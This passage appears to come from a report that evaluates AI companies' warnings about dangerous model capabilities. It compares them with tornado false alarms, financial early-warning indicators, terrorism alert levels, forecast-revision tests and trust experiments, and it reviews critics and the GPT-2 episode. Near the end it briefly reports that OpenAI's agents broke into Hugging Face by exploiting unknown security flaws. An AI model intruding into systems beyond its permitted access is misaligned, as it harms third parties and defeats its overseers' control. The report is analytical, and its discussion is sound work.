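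Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between actual and perceived false alarms. People are poor at estimating how many warnings are false alarms. Respondents in the south-eastern surveys put the share at 39% on average, but the true average for their counties was about 87%. In Trainor and colleagues' study, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the counties. Lim and colleagues found no correlation between the perceived and actual ratios.

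People also mean different things by a false alarm. About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues spoke to described it as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. When people are asked how often false alarms happen, their answers may therefore reflect how much they resent warnings as well as how many failed warnings they remember.

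This may help explain the strangest result, that people in the south-east who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act. Those who thought warnings more accurate were also more likely to act, and the two perceptions were almost unrelated. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. An earlier study of students in Nebraska, which Lim and colleagues cite, found the opposite, so it would be unwise to rely on either result.

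The disagreement about the actual ratio is harder to explain away, because the estimates are incompatible if taken at face value. Trainor and colleagues estimate that a county ratio ten points higher goes with 18% lower odds of taking any action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter. In one pair of the south-eastern surveys, the same difference goes with 6% higher odds of acting, and the 95% confidence interval runs only from 3% lower to 15% higher.

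But Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution, and their result is less certain than a result from 804 interviews would normally be. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the study compares at most 17 different ratios. If answers within a county had a correlation of 0.1, the design-effect formula used earlier for correlated warnings would make the 804 interviews equivalent to about 143 independent ones. Only 11% of the phone numbers called led to an interview, and 31% of those who took part were over 65, compared with about 13% of people in the areas studied.

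The counties in the south-eastern surveys averaged fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years, so chance alone could easily move a county's false-alarm ratio by nine or ten percentage points. Such random error makes a real effect look smaller. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm, which left less variation to study. Participants were also recalling a past tornado, while Trainor and colleagues asked about one from the previous few weeks.

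Casualties matter more than what people tell an interviewer, but Simmons and Sutter couldn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and places with more false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The studies make a moderate false alarm effect plausible without establishing one. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning, which seems too confident when the other two studies suggest that false alarms do harm. The studies all suggest that opinion polls are a poor way to judge whether false alarms do damage, because people's impressions had so little to do with the actual record.

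### Signals before a financial crisis

Economists have a closer equivalent to the overlapping AI warnings. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart developed the signals approach in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). They studied 20 countries from 1970 to 1995 and looked for monthly statistics that moved unusually before a currency collapsed. Other researchers later applied the method to banking crises.

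For each indicator, such as exports, the researcher picks a cut-off that is extreme by a country's own historical standards. Every month in which the indicator is beyond the cut-off counts as a signal. A signal is correct if a crisis begins within the next 24 months, and false if none does.

The researcher then calculates the noise-to-signal ratio by dividing the share of quiet months with a signal by the share of pre-crisis months with one. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means signals are as common in quiet times as before a crisis. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart chose the cut-off for each indicator that gave the lowest ratio.

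| Indicator | Crises with at least one signal | Pre-crisis months with a signal | Quiet months with a signal | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 57% | 25% | 5% | About 0.2 |
| Exports | 85% | 17% | 7% | About 0.4 |

A single crisis can produce up to 24 correct signals, so the monthly count can include the same event many times, just as the issuer claimed four hits from one crossing. It also counts a signal one month before the crisis the same as one two years before, although only the earlier signal leaves much time to respond.

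Counting crises instead of months avoids the repetition but can be even more misleading. Exports signalled 85% of crises in advance, but an indicator that gave signals at random in 7% of months would give at least one in the two years before a crisis 82% of the time (1 − 0.93²⁴). The comparison is rough because real signals tend to come in runs, but it shows how easily an indicator can pass this test by chance. Similarly, an AI company that warned about a few of its launches each year could say it had warned before almost any crossing, as long as the window was long enough.

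Another weakness is that the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the crises. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how well the method would have worked for someone using it in late 1996, just before the Asian financial crisis. Its forecasts were somewhat informative but unreliable. Two rival methods did worse.

Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating Early Warning Indicators of Banking Crises*, asked what a regulator would need from a signal. Using quarterly data from 26 economies, they tested each indicator separately at every horizon up to five years before a crisis. At a six-quarter horizon, for example, they compared an indicator's values exactly six quarters before each crisis with its values in normal times, and left out the other pre-crisis quarters. Each crisis therefore counts once at each horizon, however many signals came before it.

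Their measure is the probability that the indicator was higher before a randomly chosen crisis than in a randomly chosen normal quarter. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Drehmann and Juselius then added two requirements:

- *Timing.* The indicator has to be informative somewhere between five years and 18 months before a crisis. Banks need time to build up capital after a regulator tells them to, so a later signal would be of little use for that purpose.
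- *Stability.* The indicator must not become less informative as the crisis gets closer. Regulators tend to wait for confirmation before they act, and a signal that fades may persuade them that the danger has passed.

They found two indicators that did consistently well. The amount by which the ratio of credit to GDP exceeded its long-term trend worked best years before a crisis. The share of income that borrowers spent on repaying debt worked best closer to the crisis. Counting every signal within a single long window would have hidden this difference.

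The same requirements would change the score of the issuer that warned at months 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 about a crossing that came at month 14. If people needed six months to prepare, only the warnings from months 3 and 6 would be early enough, out of the four that came true. The issuer would get credit for one crossing with 11 months' notice. If it had lowered its probability from 60% to 30% as the crossing approached, it would fail on stability, even though those four warnings came true.

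The timing requirement would be hard for real AI warnings to meet. If network defenders needed 90 days' notice, OpenAI's November 2025 warning about hacking would come 11 days too late, because its precaution came 79 days later. The August 2026 warning about Astra would come more than two months too late, though both warnings could still count as accurate.

This approach doesn't create more independent evidence. Many of the banking crises in the sample began in 2007 and 2008 and had common causes, so an indicator that happened to fit that episode would seem to work in many countries.

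### An alert level that hardly ever came down

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a colour-coded scale of terrorism risk with five levels, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level began at yellow, the middle of the scale, and never went below it. Officials raised it to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, for between ten days and a month each time.

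After that they mostly changed the level for particular places or industries. In August 2006, when British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, officials put flights from Britain to the United States at red and all other commercial flights at orange. The red alert ended within days, but air travel stayed at orange until the system closed in April 2011.

A traveller can't use an alert that is in force every day to judge whether today is more dangerous than yesterday. The decision to raise it may have been right, since the plot was real. But the level soon stopped providing new information, so airlines and passengers had no further reason to change their behaviour because of it.

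Nobody could score the alerts for accuracy either, because officials gave no probability and usually didn't define the event they were warning about. No major attack followed the national orange alerts, but extra security may have deterred one, and officials kept most of the underlying intelligence secret.

In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, appointed a task force to review the colour-coded alert system. It found that the alerts worked better for police forces, local governments and companies than for the general public, who were indifferent at best and at worst had lost confidence in them. The task force wanted warnings to be more specific and aimed at the people who could use them. It also wanted officials to return each alert to the normal level promptly unless they had a reason not to. Its members disagreed about whether to keep the colours.

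The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the scale in April 2011. It has two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is credible, specific and about to happen. Each alert must summarise the threat and explain what the government is doing and what people can do. It expires on a set date unless officials decide to extend it.

These rules set such a high standard for an alert that officials issued none in the first four years. In December 2015 the department added a third product, the bulletin, to describe general trends when it had no specific threat to report. Bulletins also have expiry dates, but officials repeatedly followed one with another that described much the same danger. An expiry date makes an issuer reconsider a warning, but it can't prevent routine renewals.

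### From tornadoes to AI thresholds

Brooks and Correia could tell a higher cut-off from a loss of skill because they had thousands of cases. A scorer needs about 90 independent events before a change and 90 after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 50%. The United States has more than 90 tornadoes in an average month. They often come in outbreaks, so not all are independent, but a few years still provide plenty of independent events. The AI record has two or three crossings, so if an AI company became more reluctant to warn, nobody could detect the change from its hits and misses.

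Tornado warnings also resolve quickly, because they usually last less than an hour and surveyors can look for damage soon afterwards. By contrast, OpenAI's biology warnings of early 2025 still had no agreed outcome in late 2026. The Weather Service judges its own warnings, much as AI companies do, but people whose homes were damaged can check its findings.

A bigger difference is that a model crosses a given threshold for the first time only once. Suppose a company issues six warnings about one threshold, each for a separate period, and the crossing comes in the last period. Five of the six warnings are false alarms, a ratio of 83%. That is higher than the ratio for tornado warnings, but the two aren't comparable, because tornado forecasters have repeated chances to issue a correct warning. For one AI threshold, each additional warning before the crossing can only raise the false alarm ratio.

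Financial crises are closer to the AI case, since any one country has few of them and economists must pool data from many countries to study them. A scorer could likewise combine AI warnings across companies and thresholds. The result would be rough, because companies define their thresholds differently and often rely on similar evidence. A company's series of warnings also ends when it first crosses a threshold, whereas economists can return a country to the sample after it recovers from a crisis.

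That permanence also limits how far the lesson from the terrorism alerts applies. A plot can collapse and leave the public safer, so a permanent orange level was probably wrong for much of the time. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems will still be able to do so next year, and OpenAI would have no reason to let Astra's Critical classification expire. A forecast that some model will cross a threshold "in the near future" does need an end date. A precautionary classification needs at least a date for reviewing the evidence, because the company applied it without establishing that the model had the ability.

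## Experiments on false alarms, changing forecasts and trust

When a forecast expires or a classification comes up for review, the issuer has to repeat the warning, strengthen it or withdraw it. Probability theory limits how an honest forecast can change over time, and outsiders can check a long record against those limits even if they don't know the outcomes. Psychologists have also studied whether people trust an issuer more or less for changing its forecast, mostly in experiments involving snow, icy roads and small cash prizes.

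### Changes that nobody could predict

Suppose an issuer gives a 20% chance that a model will cross a threshold by the end of the year, and expects a new test result next month. It thinks there is a 25% chance of an alarming result, which would raise its forecast to 50%. Any other result would lower the forecast to 10%. The probability-weighted average of the two possible forecasts is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, which is today's forecast.

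If a forecaster uses all the available information, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change in a forecast from the previous changes. A forecaster who expected the forecast to average 30% next month would already have reason to say 30% today. A forecast for a fixed event can still change a great deal.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) used this rule to test forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions should have been uncorrelated, but they were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again, which suggests that they were reacting to news too slowly.

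An AI company that moves from "near" to "on the cusp" to "expected" over several launches may be doing the same. But one rising series is poor evidence of slow updating, because any series that ends with a crossing must rise overall. The test therefore also has to include warnings about crossings that never happened.

The test also needs a lot of data. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposes pooling forecasts across events to make the test more powerful when each event has only a few. Pooling AI warnings across companies and thresholds could help in the same way, although correlated warnings would add less information.

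### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

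If the forecast is p today and q tomorrow, and q averages p, then the expected value of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), simplifies to the same expression, so the two are equal. In the example above, both are 0.03.

An issuer might forecast 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, then 1 when the crossing happens. The movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.54. Uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero, so the reduction is 0.16, less than a third of the movement.

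A single series shows very little about the issuer, even when it looks as bad as this one. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% and learns the answer all at once will jump to 100% one time in five, with a movement of 0.64, and fall to zero the other four times, with a movement of 0.04, so the average movement is exactly 0.16. The 0.54 becomes suspicious only if movement exceeds the reduction on average over many series. For forecasters like this one, it would take about 90 series to distinguish an average movement of 0.21, instead of 0.16, from chance.

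Too much movement on average suggests that the issuer overreacts to news, and too little suggests that it underreacts. A forecast that climbs from 20% to 100% in eight equal steps has a movement of only 0.08, half the reduction in uncertainty. If an issuer's forecasts regularly climbed like this, the issuer would be underreacting to news, the same problem that Nordhaus found.

The test suits AI warnings in one respect, because it works between any two dates and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a threshold was crossed. Someone could apply it to a long list of biology forecasts without resolving the argument about precautions. But it requires numbers, which the companies' warnings don't include. It also can't detect an issuer that ignores the evidence. If an issuer says 20% at every launch, its forecast never moves and its uncertainty never falls, so it passes the test until the outcomes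 are known.

People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. If readers of AI warnings do the same, they will make too much of a small rise in a benchmark score and too little of a working attack on a hardened browser.

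### Repeating "soon" at every launch

An issuer may say at every launch that a crossing is likely "within a year". Whether these warnings are consistent depends on whether the year is counted from each new warning. Suppose that in every quarter, a crossing that hasn't happened yet has a 20% chance of happening. The chance of a crossing in the next 12 months is then 59%. If a quarter passes without one, the chance is still 59%, because the 12 months now end a quarter later.

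The chance of a crossing by a fixed date should fall as that date approaches. The table shows what happens if the issuer keeps forecasting 59% for the same deadline.

| Quarters left before the deadline | Correct forecast at a constant 20% hazard | Hazard per quarter implied by repeating 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 1 | 20% | 59% |

By the last quarter, the issuer's unchanged forecast implies that the danger per quarter has almost tripled. New evidence may justify that increase, but the issuer should say what the evidence is. Someone who reads only the headline figure would think nothing had changed.

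Even a moving forecast should usually fall after a quiet period, because the issuer doesn't know the true hazard. Suppose it thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 30% a quarter. Its forecast for the next 12 months is then 55%. Four quarters without a crossing are 2.7 times as likely under the lower hazard, so the probability of the lower hazard rises from 50% to 73%, and the forecast for the following 12 months falls to 46%. To justify repeating 55%, the issuer would need new evidence that is 2.7 times as likely under the higher hazard.

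A quiet quarter matters more when the issuer expected more danger in it. In the earlier five-quarter example, the benchmark trend gave hazards of 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, which imply a 69% chance at the start of a crossing by the end of the fifth quarter. After two quiet quarters the forecast should still be 66%, because a crossing that early was unlikely. After four it should be 50%. An issuer can therefore be justified in holding its forecast almost steady for months, but only if it said beforehand that it expected the danger to come late.

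OpenAI used the phrase "in the near future" about biology in February 2025 and again in April, but the phrase is too vague to show whether its forecast had fallen slightly, stayed the same or risen. If the phrase had first meant a 59% chance by February 2026, a constant hazard would have lowered that chance to about 53% by April 2025, because less time remained, and the same words would fit both numbers.

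### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early experimental work on false alarms and described it in the book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one set of experiments, volunteers expected an electric shock after three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

Breznitz wanted to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour, since one can change without the other. If people respond to AI warnings as Breznitz's participants responded to the threat of a shock, the first warning in a series will prompt most of the action, and stronger ones later will add little. But waiting three minutes for a shock is very different from hearing announcements about new models for a year and a half.

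*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether fewer false alarms lead to better decisions. About 350 students played road managers who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost an imaginary $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students whether to salt, using a different cut-off for each group, and some students also saw the probability of freezing. The table shows average costs per night, calculated from the probability of freezing.

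| Aid advised salting when the chance of freezing was at least | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only a temperature forecast, with no advice, also had an average cost of $1,084, so advice with the most false alarms was no better than none. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30%, the kind of change that Roulston and Smith had modelled, saved $16, which could easily have been chance. Adding the probability at the 20% cut-off saved $59, or about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, but this closed less than half of the gap between the students' decisions and the best possible ones, which would have cost $920.

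The students rated advice with the 40% cut-off at least as trustworthy as any other, but their decisions matched it no more often than the decisions of students without advice would have by chance. So even if a survey finds that people trust an issuer with few false alarms, they may not act on its next warning.

The false alarm rates also covered a narrow range, from 53% to 68%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would still heed warnings if nine in ten were false alarms, which may happen when an issuer rightly warns about thresholds that are unlikely to be crossed.

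Bolton and Katok measured how trust declines as false alarms accumulate. In their experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. In one version, protection cost 75 tokens and the loss occurred in half of the rounds on average, so taking the risk was the sensible default. Students should have paid only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. In those rounds, students who saw the probability chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 62% for students who saw only a recommendation.

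After adjusting for experience with the game, each additional false alarm reduced the odds that students would follow a forecast and abandon the default by about 5% when they could see the probability and about 9% when they had only a recommendation. At these rates, ten false alarms would cut the odds by roughly 42% with probabilities and 61% without.

This is probably the most relevant laboratory result for AI warnings, which also ask people to depart from what they would normally do. When recommendations supported the default, they worked slightly better than probabilities, with 86% correct choices compared with 81%. Giving people both worked nearly as well as the better format in each case.

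### Changing a forecast or getting it wrong

Forecasters sometimes hesitate to change a forecast because they fear losing people's trust. In October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of historic winds there. By late Friday, the day before the storm, they could see that the danger was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the warning. The extreme winds did not come, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

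*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) uses that case to introduce three experiments with students. The students saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, then advised a school whether to close. The penalty was 2 points for closing and 6 points for staying open in 6 inches of snow or more. Forecasts were inconsistent if Tuesday's differed from Monday's, and inaccurate if Tuesday's differed from the actual snowfall. After learning the outcome, students rated their trust on a six-point scale.

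The table gives the effects in standard deviations, then the average trust ratings for the two cases that matter most to a forecaster deciding whether to update a prediction.

| Students | Trust lost through inaccuracy | Trust lost through inconsistency | Rating if the forecast changed and was right | Rating if it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 363 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
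| 162 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 158 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did in every comparison, and Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy to look consistent. But the best-controlled comparison, in the bottom row, gives the weakest support for this conclusion. In the first two experiments, every error changed whether the school should close, but only half of the inconsistencies did. When Burgeno and Joslyn made errors and inconsistencies equal in this respect, inconsistency reduced trust much more than it had before, and the difference between the last two columns was no longer statistically significant.

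A forecaster also can't know in advance that the new forecast is right. If it has an 80% chance of being right and the old one has a 20% chance, the students' average ratings for all four combinations give an expected rating of 3.18 for changing the forecast and 3.06 for keeping it in the first experiment. In the second experiment, the expected ratings are 3.22 and 3.19. In the third, they are 3.15 and 3.23, so a forecaster who cared only about ratings would do slightly better by keeping a forecast that is probably wrong.

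These differences are too small to guide policy, but they show that forecasters who update honestly don't reliably gain public trust. Relying on an outdated forecast does much more harm. If Monday's forecast was 4 inches and there is now an 80% chance of 6, a school that trusts the old forecast and stays open has an expected penalty of 4.8 points, compared with 2 points if it closes.

An AI company faces the same temptation to look steady, which it can do by repeating a warning after the evidence has weakened or by delaying a stronger one until the next launch. An unchanging forecast passes the movement test and may please the public, so exposing a company that doesn't update its forecasts when it should requires scoring them against outcomes and simple baselines.

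Students gave Tuesday's forecast at least six times as much weight as Monday's when making their own estimates. In the second experiment, when the latest forecast was 4 inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed since Monday and 9% if it had not. They seem to have taken the change as a sign of uncertainty and become more careful.

In a larger follow-up, *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on a snowstorm in February 2017. The odds of a lower trust rating rose by 15% for each inch of difference between forecast and outcome, but fell by about 7% for each inch of difference between the two forecasts. Surprisingly, this means students trusted forecasts slightly more if they had changed.

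The choice of storm may explain this. About 61% of the changes were upward, and in 72% of those cases more snow fell than the second forecast predicted, so students may have been rewarding forecasts that moved in the right direction. Also, fewer of the changes affected whether a school should close. The result may therefore apply to AI warnings that grow stronger before a crossing, but it gives little reassurance to a company that has to withdraw one.

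### Giving numbers and reasons

Half of the students in the 2023 experiment also saw the probability of 6 inches or more. Seeing it reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20% (plausible range 1% to 35%), but average trust rose only from 3.82 to 3.99 out of 6. Probabilities also reduced the damage from forecast errors, perhaps because a forecast of 4 inches with a 30% chance of 6 seems less wrong when 6 inches fall. They improved decisions by only about 0.06 points per decision.

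The numbers probably have to be reliable to have this effect. In the first of the 2020 experiments, some students saw probabilities from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow came half the time regardless of the forecast. Those probabilities had no significant effect on trust. An AI company that starts publishing percentages may therefore gain little trust from them unless they are well calibrated. People can't check that until they know how enough of the warnings turned out.

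A low probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. This is a serious problem for warnings of severe but improbable harm. A 5% chance of a crossing may justify expensive safeguards, but many people will read it as a reason to relax. Stating the cut-off for action next to the probability might help, an idea supported by the good results from combining advice with probabilities.

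There is less evidence on whether explaining the advice makes people follow it. Bolton and Katok ran a second study with 118 students, some of whom learned exactly how the game calculated its recommendations from costs and probabilities. This explanation did not significantly increase how often they followed advice to abandon the default, but showing students the probability did.

None of these experiments tested the effect of explaining why a particular forecast changed. The snow forecasts changed without explanation, yet students still relied mostly on the newer one, probably because they knew from experience that weather forecasts improve as the day approaches. Readers of AI warnings have no such experience. A company may change its warning because of a new test result, because it has reworded the threshold or because a product launch is coming. Giving a specific reason would probably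 help readers tell these apart, though this is a guess.

### From snow days to AI warnings

The students in these experiments were mostly about 19 years old and knew that nobody would get hurt, but PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) described LeClerc and Joslyn's results as showing how "the public" responds. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research suggesting that people outside universities use probabilities about as well as students do, so the participants' age may be a smaller problem than the task.

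Participants in the snow experiments saw between 24 and 130 forecasts and learned the outcome of each within minutes. Anyone following AI warnings has seen two or three crossings in two years, some disputed. The closest match to the AI situation is the trust that students reported before they learned how much snow had fallen. Inconsistent forecasts lowered that trust by only 0.17 to 0.39 standard deviations in the 2020 experiments. If AI warnings work the same way, a company would lose little trust by changing its forecast while the outcome is still unknown. But these students had seen outcomes in earlier rounds, and people who have no track record to judge by may rely more on whether the issuer sounds consistent.

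Trust lost through poor early forecasts may also be hard to regain. In an earlier road-salting experiment, students rated a set of fairly accurate forecasts 2.9 out of 5 when they saw them first, but 2.4 when they had seen poor forecasts before them. If companies issue vague warnings now, people may be slow to believe better ones later.

Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish confidence in a forecast, which people base on past performance, from trust in the forecaster's intentions. Their snow experiments measured only the first, using forecasts from imaginary weather services with nothing to sell. An AI company profits from the models it warns about, so some people will doubt its motives however well it forecasts, and publishing probabilities may not change that.

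Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people may tolerate changes in a forecast better than changes in what officials tell them to do. They note that conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina led some people to stay, while changing snow forecasts made students more careful. An AI company that revises its estimate of a model's ability may therefore lose less trust than one that keeps changing its advice to people who defend computer networks. Laboratory results alone can't establish how people would respond, because the tornado studies, which involved real danger, reached different conclusions about whether false alarms make people less likely to act.

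There seems to be no comparable experiment on repeated warnings about AI. A useful one would show people a series of warnings about successive models over several weeks and leave most of the outcomes unresolved. Some participants would see the same words each time, some a changing probability, and others the probability with a reason for each change. The researchers should measure what participants do, such as how much of a budget they spend on protection, because the students in the road-salting experiment gave high ratings to advice they didn't follow.

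## The dispute over whether AI companies' warnings are credible

AI companies sell the models they warn about, and many critics think this explains the warnings. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. Jones argues that years of warnings about job losses and loss of control have not come true, and that the public can no longer tell whether a warning reflects a real catastrophe or an upcoming share sale. Jones still considers AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure a serious danger, and complains that exaggeration weakens the case for acting on it.

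Critics disagree about what the companies gain. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 for including a frightening anecdote about the model but leaving out the testers' prompts and interventions. This criticism is more useful than most because anyone can check it by comparing the card with a fuller account of the test.

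Other critics point to the companies' plans to sell shares on the stock market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, both companies called for international coordination to slow AI development in the same fortnight of June 2026 in which they filed confidentially to sell shares. The article also says both released their most powerful models in that fortnight, but it dates OpenAI's release to late April. Because both companies release models often, many of their warnings will come close to a release whatever their motives.

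A third suspected aim is favourable regulation. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that experts and former government evaluators thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as AI in war. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies, which flood the debate with possible future risks, to cigarette makers, which held off regulation by calling for more research.

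An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly argues that talk of danger keeps regulators away, while Jones suspects the companies want regulation that would raise their rivals' costs. The warnings fit either theory, so the companies' lobbying is better evidence of their motives. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, says OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state bills that would have required outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI's calls for independent auditors deserve less weight, but its lobbying isn't evidence of whether its models are dangerous.

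### GPT-2

Both sides of this argument cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first declined to release in full. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing.

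In the announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It released a small version at once and three larger ones over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Size of the version released | What OpenAI had learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
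| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI used the delay to have outside researchers study the model. In August, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group of readers found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which of the model's articles to show the readers, as a propagandist would.

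OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported further tests in November. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small gain over the August version as a reason to release the full model, although the gain over the May version was more than four times as large. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

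OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on without other evidence. If one post in 100 came from the model, and the detector misclassified 5% of the model's posts and 5% of human posts, only about one in six flagged posts would be the model's.

OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no instances of misuse. Its full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), judged the threat from low-skilled attackers less immediate than the company had thought. However, OpenAI published its finding of no misuse on the day it released the full model, so the finding covers months when the public had only the smaller versions and can't show that an immediate full release would have been harmless.

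Critics objected from the start. In 2019, the digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI was hinting at GPT-2's dangers without backing them up, and others already suspected that the company was seeking publicity. By 2024, anyone could train a model of this class for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). People who remember the episode as a prediction that GPT-2 would wreck public debate count it as a false alarm.

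Defenders can reply that OpenAI was right about the model's ability, since it did write convincing text and propaganda, and that OpenAI never said when harm would come or how much there would be. The two sides are judging different claims. The 2019 announcement holds up well as a warning about capability, but it included no deadline or test for its warning about harm.

Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement and later moved to Anthropic, gave perhaps the fairest verdict in an essay that Willison quotes. He thinks well-founded forecasts of AI risks do come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He considers this a big problem when people use such forecasts to justify policy now. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's June 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown, so the lesson of GPT-2 applies to Anthropic's warnings as well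 as OpenAI's.

### What a motive shows

A company with a reason to exaggerate may still be right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would warn 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 60% of the time about a safe one, its warning should raise the reader's estimate to 27%. If it would warn 90% of the time in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%. The warning should lower the estimate only if the company would warn more often about safe models than about dangerous ones, which hardly any critic claims. A motive to exaggerate is therefore a reason to give a warning less weight and to look for evidence the company doesn't control.

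Some of the criticism is that AI companies are behaving irresponsibly, and it would be just as strong if everything in their warnings were true. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport responds to the June paper by imagining a carmaker that publishes an animation of its own trucks catching fire, then says it can do nothing because less cautious carmakers exist. Newport calls this "doom trolling".

The companies' best defense of their warnings' accuracy is that models did cross some of the thresholds they warned about. OpenAI, for example, found that Astra had crossed its threshold for hacking. OpenAI made that finding itself, but the break-in at Hugging Face gives outsiders further evidence. The attack required at least three previously unknown security flaws, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to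 expect models capable of it. Epoch AI published this after the attack, when it was easier to pick out the evidence that had pointed the right way, but the benchmark scores existed beforehand. OpenAI also has little to gain from news that its agents broke into another company.

Critics can fairly answer that people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and none has happened. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* discusses why with Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tested the hacking abilities of Meta's models. Saxe also wrote the essay *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. The failed predictions are a good reason to doubt forecasts of disaster, but not warnings about what AI models can do, and most of those predictions had nothing to do with AI companies.

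### Acts that cost money

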